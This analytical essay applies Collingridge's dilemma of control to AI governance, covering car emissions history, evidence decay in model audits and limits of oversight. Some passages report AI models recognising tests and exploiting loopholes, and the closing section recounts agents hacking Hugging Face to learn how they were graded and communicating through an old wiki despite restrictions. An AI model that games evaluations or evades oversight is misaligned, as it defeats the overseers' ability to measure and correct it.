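# The Collingridge dilemma and AI: poor knowledge of the risks alongside growing dependence

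## The dilemma of control and the order it assumes

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in the governance of technology. People can change a technology most easily while it is young, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its harms to say what ought to change. By the time the harms are plain, firms, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and changing it has become expensive. The dilemma is named after David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It is now a basic point of reference in technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely effects to guide public decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the further question of whether people will learn about the harms in time to act.

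Collingridge began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms, which Croy (1996) quotes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it so that the harms do not occur. The two conditions seldom hold together. Early on, Collingridge writes on page 19 of his book, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology. Once those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Later writers call the first half of the dilemma the information problem and the second the power problem. Collingridge's wording for the power problem is fairly mild, since he calls control difficult and "not rarely impossible", which leaves room for cases where it succeeds late and at great expense.

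Both halves of the dilemma assume that a technology's harms are unknown at first, and that its spread then reveals them and makes them hard to remove. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three underlying assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. The first is that a technology has an early and a late phase, although they remark that Collingridge was not very specific about which is which. The second is that its effects become knowable as it develops. The third is that some actor outside the process, typically a government, observes the technology and steers it. For AI the second assumption matters most, because late control is only possible if wide use reveals the harm to people who still have some power over the technology.

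### The car and its exhaust

Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the motor car. In Croy's retelling, people in 1908 could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, the problems with leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Seventy years later everyone could see these effects, but few could do much about them.

The history of exhaust fumes follows this order closely for several decades. Los Angeles had its first severe smog in 1943, and some residents thought it was a Japanese chemical attack, as Gardiner (2021) recounts in *National Geographic*. According to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early American emissions law, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit was the first to establish which substances produce smog and by what reactions. He published on the problem in 1950, more than forty years after the date when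 Collingridge thought the car was still easy to change.

The dispute over car exhausts continued after the cause of smog was known. Scientific American's *The Decades-Long War on Smog* describes the car industry's resistance to Haagen-Smit and his ally Beckman, and how Beckman made the case for cleaner exhausts to Henry Ford II in person in the late 1960s. In 1964 California required simple emission controls on cars of the 1966 model year, and Congress followed with a similar rule for 1968 models. Autocar's *Vehicular pollution isn't really a problem* reproduces a complaint that a motoring magazine was still printing in 1970, that the American government had thrust a "purely local problem" upon the manufacturers.

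Serious control began in 1970, when the Clean Air Act required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars by 1975, according to a timeline from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). President Nixon set up the agency the same year. The EPA's *Milestones* lists the limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile by 1975, and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides by 1976, a figure the government later revised. Many people thought the nitrogen oxide limit almost unattainable, according to Legal Planet's *Cars, Smog, and EPA*, but it pushed car companies into breakthroughs with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Gardiner reports that American air has become 77 percent cleaner since the Act, although the country has more people and more cars. Today's cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970,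 according to a professor of environmental law in Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

So late control was slow and costly, as Collingridge said, but it worked. The Act came twenty-seven years after the first bad smog. The delay was survivable because anyone in Los Angeles could see the harm, which grew gradually and shrank again when emissions fell. It also helped that the remedy was an addition to the car that left engines, roads and suburbs as they were. The law did not try to undo the dependence on cars that had built up since 1908, and nobody has undone it.

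Lead in petrol fits this story poorly, because the warning came at the start. In 1925, around the time the United States adopted leaded petrol, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The EPA began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, half a century later, and prohibited it fully after 1995. Lead in the air fell by 94 percent between 1980 and 1999. Ignorance is therefore only one reason societies fail to act early, and a technology whose harms experts foresee may become just as hard to remove.

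### Collingridge's terms and remedies

Collingridge devoted most of his book to looking for ways around the dilemma, and developed several terms for the purpose. One is *entrenchment*, which occurs as other technologies, firms, habits and interests adjust to a technology. Croy describes it as growing interdependence, so that changing one developed technology means changing many others. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track.

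A decision is highly *corrigible* if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, and if the mistake costs little and can be fixed fast. (AI safety researchers now use the word differently, for an AI system that does not resist correction by people.) *Control cost* is the cost of applying the remedy once someone has found the mistake. A technology is *insensitive to error* when people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly and the final result differs little from what the correct choice would have produced. A town that buys ten small generators of a poor design has made a more corrigible mistake than a town that has spent the same money on one large power station.

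These terms reflect Collingridge's view that nobody can list the possible outcomes of a young technology. This rules out the usual method for decisions under risk, in which the decision-maker lists the outcomes, assigns each a probability and chooses the option with the best expected result. Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows through the discovery of errors and that no one can finally justify a belief. He therefore thought it more sensible to ask how quickly people would notice that a technology had gone wrong and how easily they could change course. He believed a planner could answer this by examining the technology itself, without forecasting how it would interact with the world.

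In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) identify seven remedies in Collingridge's work. Three follow almost directly from the definitions: choosing technologies insensitive to error, choosing those that society can steer at low cost, and managing entrenchment, which includes continuing to monitor technologies already in place.

- Keep options open. A society with several technical options does not have to rely on any one of them. Many small units leave more room for a change of course than a few large ones, although the small units give up some economies of scale.
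- Escape the "hedging circle". Collingridge's example was energy planning. Planners forecast generous growth in demand and build supply to match, consumers adjust to plentiful supply by using more, and the forecast appears to have been right. The planners count the cost of a shortage as the only cost of error, so expanding the existing system always looks safer than smaller-scale supply or saving energy.
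- Reduce the dogmatism of experts. Specialists tend to be too optimistic about the technologies they work on, and the large organisations that commission their work have an interest in the answer. Genus and Stirling cite the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to determine a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.
- Avoid diseconomies of scale. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure may all make a technology cheaper to run. They also make it slow and expensive to correct. Collingridge applied these indicators to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

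These remedies have had much less attention than the problem they address. Genus and Stirling argue that this is true of the literature on responsible innovation, a field of research and policy that tries to build public values into new technologies from the beginning. Writers in the field constantly cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of Collingridge's thinking. This finding is limited to that field, but it fits the way people usually present the dilemma, as a single sentence about bad timing.

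The remedies also have weaknesses. Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution, because no one had thought of the problem. Speed can also matter more than flexibility, as in the search for a treatment for AIDS. Croy therefore asks only that some of the options under development be corrigible. He also points out that prediction is a matter of degree, since people could foresee the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a petrol car in 1908. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge's preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which seem to require large and urgent ones.

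Croy is right about what the advice would require people to give up. His objection does less to undermine the preference for designs that are easier to withdraw, since someone comparing two designs can often tell which one that is without knowing what will go wrong. But the point about degrees matters when applying the dilemma to a new technology, because there is a wide range between complete ignorance and full knowledge, and a decision to restrict something may need only a rough idea of the danger.

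### Knowledge and control as separate conditions

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, extended the argument by testing it against about forty years of regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) treats knowledge and control as two sets of conditions that vary between issues as well as over the life of a single technology. Knowledge conditions concern what the risks are, what causes them and what would reduce them. Control conditions include technical competence, legal authority, administrative capacity and political support. Each set may be strong or weak, which gives four combinations, though Parson does not draw this grid himself. He describes six groups of cases, three that societies have managed well and three badly, and warns that the groups overlap and are not a taxonomy.

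Conditions for control are best where a technology is new but its pollutants are familiar. Parson disputes Collingridge's assumption that a poorly understood technology must have poorly understood harms. A new industrial process still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists know how those substances move and what they do. Regulators also have the tools to limit them. Controls in these cases usually lag behind the industry's growth and then catch up. Parson counts this as success only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

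The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation are poorly understood but well controlled. The worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so neither calculation nor experience measures the risk reliably. Yet a small number of competent organisations run the plants, aviation designs are fairly standard, engineers can build in several layers of safeguards, and the public fears a disaster enough that no one seriously opposes strict rules. As evidence, Parson cites estimates of no radiation deaths among the public from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and of roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 later cancer deaths from Chernobyl in 1986, against some 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. He concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge technologies whose worst disasters are rare.

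Parson places certain kinds of scientific research further along the same line. In the 1970s biologists feared that early recombinant DNA experiments might release dangerous organisms, and later critics raised similar fears about making lethal influenza viruses more transmissible. Others worried that particle colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of any of these outcomes. Control was strong because public agencies fund much of the research and could impose a pause, and scientists did halt the DNA work while they assessed it. The DNA and collider research then went ahead without catastrophe, though Parson leaves open whether this was good management or luck.

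The hard cases have weak conditions on both sides. Some involve a newly identified mechanism of harm. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when the chemists Molina and Rowland showed in the 1970s that the chlorine these compounds release destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Scientists needed time to test the claim, companies with money at stake joined the dispute, and governments had few suitable instruments ready. Parson also puts car smog on this list. Once Haagen-Smit's chemistry had become common knowledge, exhaust was another familiar pollutant, which suggests that an issue can move between his groups. In other hard cases, the harm depends mainly on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones and their effects on driving or on adolescents.

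Parson mentions the fourth combination, good knowledge with weak control, almost in passing. Scientists have understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and he blames most of the later controversy on interests that oppose controls. Leaded petrol is a similar case.

Parson lists AI among diffuse and weakly defined technologies, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology, cloning and climate engineering. Each of these names covers many different activities. The harms are hard to predict because they depend on how people use a general capability. The technologies are hard to control because a rule that targets the name will cover too much or too little, or researchers will work around it, as they did with clumsy bans on cloning. Parson expected such issues to become more common, and his advice leans towards acting early and revising later.

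Parson was writing in 2016, and today's argument about AI is more specifically about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them on very large amounts of text and other data, and the same model can then write software, answer medical questions or operate other programs. Their uses are as diffuse as Parson feared, but only a few companies make them. In that respect they are more like nuclear power than home biology kits.

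*Evaluations* are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model tasks and score the results, and they may use better prompts, extra tools or further training to draw out its full ability. Developers and governments look to these tests for evidence about a harm before wide use has caused it, which nobody had for the car in 1908.

*Interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Training automatically sets billions of numbers inside the model, so no engineer writes the rules it uses to reach an answer, and none can simply read them from those numbers. If researchers could read the rules, they could learn about a danger without waiting for an accident or happening to run the right test.

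## The view that AI leaves governments without knowledge and without control

Evaluations and interpretability are young fields, and people are adopting AI while researchers are still working out the methods. Some writers therefore fear that governments will lose control of AI without ever learning its risks, whereas Collingridge described technologies whose risks become clear once they are hard to control.

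This fear has three versions. The mildest is that knowledge of the risks will come late. Another is that knowledge will come but go out of date as developers replace the models researchers have studied. The most pessimistic is that people will never understand these systems well enough to control them. The three are easy to confuse because they start from the same facts about how companies build AI and how people use it.

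### Why the risks are hard to know

A model's average prediction error falls in a regular way as data and computing power increase, so developers can forecast it fairly well. They are much worse at forecasting which new tasks a larger model will be able to do. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares the appearance of new abilities to water that warms steadily and then boils, though how suddenly they appear is open to dispute.

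Kolt and his co-authors regard AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from that of the parts. They apply this to a model's surroundings as well as to the model itself. A program that predicts house prices can change what buyers pay, and the new prices then affect its next predictions. A small defect in one model can spread to every product built on it. An AI system that malfunctions at a wastewater plant could release untreated sewage, affecting human health and marine life. Even a complete understanding of a model would therefore leave much about its effects unknown.

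Researchers are a long way from such an understanding. The most authoritative survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It reports that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict what it will do in use (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It also notes that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Nobody can yet give a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harm.

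Developers know some things about their models that governments and other outsiders do not, including what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the models performed in internal tests. They also have unreleased models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders cannot easily repeat this work because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A law could require developers to disclose what they know, but it would not fill the gaps in their own knowledge.

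Meanwhile, AI use is spreading. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education. Repairing a fault in one of these models after release disrupts the services that rely on it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall them. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), greater capabilities lower the barriers to some dangerous activities, while wider adoption brings the risks into business processes and social life. Better models also tend to attract more users while making earlier research less relevant.

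### Knowledge that comes late

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and major laws take years to pass. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt useless or even harmful measures, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm. This closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues add that an ineffective early rule may become entrenched, as Collingridge feared the technology itself would.

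Waiting for better evidence can also weaken the case for action. Kolt and his co-authors give the example of lockdowns and border closures, which work best early in a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease. Once it has spread widely, officials know much more, but the measures achieve less and are harder to justify. Something similar could happen with AI systems that spread quickly and set off chains of failures.

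Kolt and his co-authors write that the central problem is that by the time people properly understand AI's capabilities and effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They add that policymakers know this difficulty from other fields. This account of the problem is more cautious than their statement that regulators face an "ongoing information deficit", which sounds like the most pessimistic version of the claim.

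Many recent writers on AI policy hold a similar view. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many risks of generative AI become apparent only after wide deployment, and legal institutions are too slow to keep up with technical change. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, applies the original form of Collingridge's dilemma to AI. *Radical Optionality* adds that governments take a long time to build the capacity to regulate well, so those that wait for the uncertainty to clear may have no time left to prepare.

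Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, think AI makes the dilemma worse, because organisations keep deploying it in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise the damage only after it has become serious. But they think adaptive rules can deal with the problem. Their model is the European Union's AI Act, which provides for "sandboxes" where developers test systems under a regulator's supervision.

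All of this fits Collingridge's order, because someone in authority does eventually learn what the harm is, as Californians learned about smog. AI may leave much less time than the car did, which is a good reason to hurry, but Collingridge's remedies still apply.

Bengio and colleagues belong mainly in this group, since they do not claim that evidence will never arrive. They report robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the evidence for some other risks comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Several jurisdictions have introduced incident reporting, and more open models may help outside researchers. Their finding that reliable testing before release has become more difficult since the beginning of 2025 is harder to fit into Collingridge's order. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the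 tests, so a method that produced good evidence about last year's models may work badly on this year's.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how long findings about a model stay true. Facchini tested language models for bias by having them decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while changing only the founder's name and university. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name but behaved differently.

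Despite these changes, the models invested more in founders from elite universities in every run, but the size of the effect varied. In the model that kept its name, the advantage shrank to about four fifths of its original size. The successors of the other models showed it at different sizes, and one showed it mostly in the decision whether to invest at all. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has the bias, perhaps because developers train them on similar data, but that a measurement of it applies only to a single model and becomes outdated when the provider changes that model.

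Providers decide when to retire or change a model. The notice they promise ranges from none to six months, and in the two cases Facchini could check, they gave less than they promised. Yet New York City, which requires independent bias audits of AI hiring tools, accepts an audit result for up to a year, during which the model behind a tool could change. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) claims more broadly that no current AI governance document states the conditions under which it stops being valid. Aviation does better, with a standard that lists the events after which a software tool must be approved again.

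Facchini's study covers one kind of bias in one invented setting, so it provides little evidence about how quickly knowledge of dangerous capabilities expires. Evidence that a model is dangerous probably lasts longer than evidence that it is safe. If a test shows that a model can carry out a cyberattack, its more capable successor probably can too, but a finding that a model cannot may no longer hold after the next release. This matters for the argument because a government that wants grounds for a restriction is looking for evidence of danger, the kind that probably lasts longer.

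Rules can also go out of date. Leicht recalls in *A Moving Target* that the EU first designed its AI Act mainly for deployed systems, then had to add provisions on general-purpose models at the last minute when the field changed. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that these thresholds may become less effective, because developers can now improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers.

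Two possible developments would make knowledge of AI's risks go out of date faster. The first is models that keep learning after release. Today's safety tests assume that training ends before then, and Centre for Future Generations' *Why We Should Regulate AI Before Deployment* warns that such models could change so much that the original results lose their relevance. The second is faster AI research. *The Closing Window for AI Governance*, also from the Centre, describes early signs that AI is speeding up parts of this research, which could compress years of progress into months.

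### When expiry keeps knowledge too low

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much loss of outdated knowledge a government can tolerate. Suppose researchers gain 10 units of knowledge about current AI models every month, and a government needs 60 units to justify and design a restriction. If none of the knowledge went out of date, the government would have enough after six months.

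Now suppose that developers release a new generation of models every two months, and only half of the existing knowledge applies to each new generation. Researchers have 20 units at the end of the first generation. They keep 10, gain another 20, and have 30 at the end of the second. The next totals are 35 and 37.5. Knowledge will never reach 60, however long the government waits, because it cannot rise above 40. At that level, each release would remove 20 units, and researchers would gain only 20 before the next one.

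If 70 percent carries over, the totals at the end of each generation are 20, 34, 43.8, 50.7, 55.5, 58.8 and 61.2. The government first has enough knowledge near the end of the seventh generation, after about 14 months, but the eighth generation arrives almost immediately and knowledge drops to about 43. In the long run, knowledge moves between 47 and 67, so the government knows enough only in the last 20 days or so of every two months.

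| Share of knowledge that carries over | First reaches 60 units | Long-run level just after a release | Long-run level just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | after 6 months | keeps rising | keeps rising |
| 80% | after about 9 months | 80 | 100 |
| 70% | after about 14 months | 47 | 67 |
| 50% | never | 20 | 40 |

Knowledge can approach at most the gain per generation divided by the share lost. If half is lost, that limit is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. More than two thirds of the knowledge must carry over for it ever to exceed 60, and more than three quarters for it to stay above 60 permanently.

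The calculation also needs a date when control becomes too expensive, say after 12 months. If all the knowledge lasts, the government has six months to spare. If 70 percent carries over, the knowledge comes two months too late, which is Collingridge's dilemma. If only half carries over, the government never knows enough, so it never reaches the later stage at which it would regret having waited. Knowledge therefore has to expire quickly enough to break Collingridge's order, in which it arrives after control has become too expensive.

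With half the knowledge carrying over, the ceiling would rise above 60 if researchers gained more than 15 units a month, or if developers left more than three months between generations. In this calculation, doubling the time between generations raises the ceiling as much as doubling the speed of research.

Real knowledge is less uniform than this. Researchers may reuse a good method even when they have to repeat every measurement. The threshold can also vary. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes that an organisation should take a decision only when its confidence, given current evidence, exceeds a level that depends on what is at stake and which mistake would be worse. One of the paper's six requirements is that the evidence remains valid over time. The framework is conceptual and the paper reports no measurements, but it shows why a single figure such as 60 is too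 simple. A temporary limit on one use of AI should need less evidence than a permanent ban.

### Knowledge that never reaches the level needed

Better research or slower releases could solve the problem of expiry, but they would not help if people could never understand the systems well enough. If human understanding in the calculation could not rise above 50 units, knowledge would stop growing after five months and never reach 60, even if nothing expired.

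Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that "oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee." Rost examines six existing arrangements for overseeing AI or comparable technologies, and orders them by how far the system's abilities exceed the overseer's. At one end is COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Nobody outside the company that makes it can check its method, but only because the method is a trade secret. If a court forced disclosure, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it.

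Frontier models are at the other end, and disclosure achieves much less for them. Rost contrasts inspecting them with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the thing they inspect. Tests of an AI model can show that it has a capability, but cannot prove that it lacks one. Unlike the smog Haagen-Smit measured, recent models can also recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights and training records is not enough to determine what it will do. For similar reasons, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) treats AI governance as an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma, because AI "can misuse itself".

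Rost rates each arrangement on six requirements drawn from political theory, including accountability and the power to correct the system. The voluntary commitments of leading AI companies do worst, failing four of the six. Rost concedes that this may be because the commitments are voluntary rather than because the models are so capable, and the six cases don't show which explanation is right. All the ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost presents the results as hypotheses.

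The theory behind them comes from *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), which distinguishes *opacity*, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from *incomprehensibility*, where they could see all of its reasoning and still be unable to follow it. Interpretability research may reduce opacity, but it could not remove incomprehensibility, which comes from the limits of the human mind.

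Legislators can hold a central bank to account by checking whether it has met its inflation target, questioning its governors and eventually replacing them. If the bank explains itself badly, they can still use the other two methods. But all three depend on legislators being able to assess performance for themselves. If an AI system far exceeded its overseers in every relevant field, they could not understand it well enough to assess its performance, and all three safeguards would fail together.

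This is the strongest argument that knowledge may never suffice, but Rost makes it about an imagined superintelligent system with a formal role in government, so it does not show that today's models are incomprehensible in this sense. People also do not always have to follow a system's reasoning to control it. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if people can judge its record, even without understanding how it reached its decisions. Rost replies that a far more capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it. The disagreement is therefore about whether overseers can find measures that the system cannot influence. This might be possible for a danger that needs a large laboratory or data centre, but it would be much harder for one that leaves no trace until the damage happens.

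The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* limits useful speculation to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. It asks whether truly transformative AI falls within that range.

### The premises of the argument

No one in this group argues that the AI systems now in use will leave governments with neither knowledge nor control. Rost comes closest, but writes about a system that does not exist. Facchini argues that evidence goes out of date, but only for one kind of audit, and finds that the direction of the bias stays the same. Reaching that conclusion requires combining these arguments and accepting four premises.

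- Nobody can foresee the serious harms of a model before it exists, either from earlier models or from general reasoning.
- What people learn afterwards never adds up to enough, because it expires too quickly or because their understanding has a limit.
- Dependence on AI keeps growing in the meantime, until governments can no longer restrict or withdraw it at a bearable cost.
- Governments need a high level of knowledge before they can act.

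The premise about foresight is too strong. Information for Practice identifies a class of risks that people generally can know in advance, those that arise when a company's most profitable use of its model conflicts with society's interests. How much policymakers need to know before acting is also partly their choice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that they count modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm, which would let them act sooner. However, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* notes that while people failed to detect some past risks, they knew about others, such as leaded petrol, and responded too late or too weakly, so more knowledge would not have been enough in those cases.

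Critics mainly dispute the premise that knowledge of AI's risks will never be sufficient. They expect researchers to learn quickly enough, or their findings to stay valid long enough, for governments to act while they still can. If so, governments face Collingridge's original problem with less time to solve it. Otherwise, waiting for better evidence gains a government nothing and makes AI harder to control every month.

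## The views that knowledge will arrive in time

Researchers who expect useful knowledge to arrive in time disagree about where it will come from. Some think people will learn about AI by using it, as they did with cars, and that AI enters the most consequential work slowly enough for rules to keep up. Others do not want to wait for harm, and expect safety research to uncover a model's dangers before anyone relies on it. The two positions are compatible, but they depend on different facts.

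### Slow adoption as time to learn

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for learning from use in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society by the same route as earlier general-purpose technologies, including ones as important as electricity and the internet. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people try the products, and organisations then change their routines and rules to use them well. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden jump in what models can do does not cause an equally sudden change in the economy. After Edison opened his first central generating station, nearly forty years passed before electricity showed up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around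 production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier listed about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will offend again. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, largely because nobody can anticipate every condition a complex model will encounter. A sepsis warning tool from the hospital software company Epic illustrates the problem. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but hospital use showed that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which happens only after somebody suspects the disease.

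Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for a similar reason. Each improvement required more driving on real roads, and safety limited how far companies could expand at each step. The more careful companies also did better commercially. Waymo leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of this difference, though they infer this from a few companies.

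Their other main claim is that AI's benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy it rather than when developers build it. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they conclude that the main defences against phishing must be email filters, secure browsers and trained staff. If they are right, governments can manage without much of the knowledge that the pessimists consider essential. Regulators can observe what happens in hospitals and on roads, where they already have powers, without understanding how a model works internally.

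In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that technical progress is easier to forecast than its social effects. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for 2026 were very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social impact. AI has not manipulated elections on the scale observers feared, and few foresaw that chatbots would reinforce some users' delusions. Because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can foresee the harms, they want governments to become better at reacting to them.

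### Regulation that catches up

Parson's history of environmental regulation gives this view some support, because controls on familiar pollutants usually caught up with the industries that produced them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also explains how growth can help regulators. Campaigners for a new rule often fail once or twice. As the number of cars or factories rises, the harm becomes harder to dismiss, and years of argument about whether controls are feasible encourage engineers to develop them. Collingridge expected growth to strengthen only the opponents of regulation. Parson, however, put AI among the hard cases.

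Adam Thierer, then a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, objected to the dilemma itself in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018). He argued that it implies a solution, which is to control a technology while it is young. He equated this with the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. He wrote that few scholars defend that principle by name, but many recommend "upstream governance" and rarely explain what it would involve. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that cites Thierer, also describes the instinct to legislate as more often unjustified than sensible.

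Thierer also doubted that governments only lose power as technology advances. Modern transport and communications helped states grow in the twentieth century, and new technologies may do so again. He expected society to "muddle through", as it had many times before. The Mercatus Center's *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020) describes muddling through as constant trial and error, through which people learn and settle into a new equilibrium.

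Thierer's criticism applies better to some of the writers who cite Collingridge than to Collingridge himself, whose remedies were mostly ways to find and correct mistakes. Both men valued trial and error, but Collingridge would have accepted a less efficient technology to keep errors easy to reverse. Thierer trusted people to adapt after an error, which is reasonable only if they still can.

### Harm that comes too fast to learn from

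Learning from use works only if regulators respond faster than AI is adopted in consequential work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and say that people should keep tracking the rate of adoption. In 2025 they knew of no case of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. They also distinguish access from real use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

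People must also be able to see a harm and trace it to its cause. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. After a transport accident, investigators can usually connect the damage to a product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Where AI resembles social media, people may come to depend on it heavily over years of wide use and still agree on little about its harms.

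Finally, society must still be able to respond after the first serious cases. Smog left decades for a response, but a pandemic started with help from AI would not. In a related objection in 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly, but argued that its dangers emerge without warning, even to developers, and justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

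Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They conceded that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisational adoption, so their argument about the economy does not cover misuse. That risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They mainly argued that restrictions would not hold. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, whereas the core techniques for building AI are widely known and rival states can match the leading models within months. Governments would therefore have to keep extending their restrictions, first to models with public weights and then perhaps to the movement of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on defences that work whatever the source of an attack, such as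 screening orders for synthetic biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. But in the internet's early years, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. Such a period is tolerable when the damage is a website that fails for a day, but it would be much worse if the attackers' advantage were in biology. They also admit that the United States has invested too little in these defences, and that its government is bad at the coordination they require. Their reply makes a strong case against relying on restrictions alone, but gives little reason to think the defences will be ready.

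Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own, "speculative". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. The chance of a nuclear war is different because no further observation is likely to settle it.

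Narayanan and Kapoor also expect an AI system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips after being told to fetch them quickly, its owner would shut it down. But a system that behaved well only while people were watching would pass such trials. They answer that deception is an engineering problem and that researchers can examine a model's internals to detect it. Learning about this danger from use therefore depends on the success of safety research.

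### The incidents of 2026 and the normal-technology view

In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, gained access to the internet during an evaluation. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call this the most prominent of several such cases. Details of other cases emerged later, including one in which agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Many AI safety researchers saw a crisis in the effort to make models follow human intentions. Kapoor and Narayanan offer what they describe as a middle ground between the views of those researchers and those of cybersecurity specialists.

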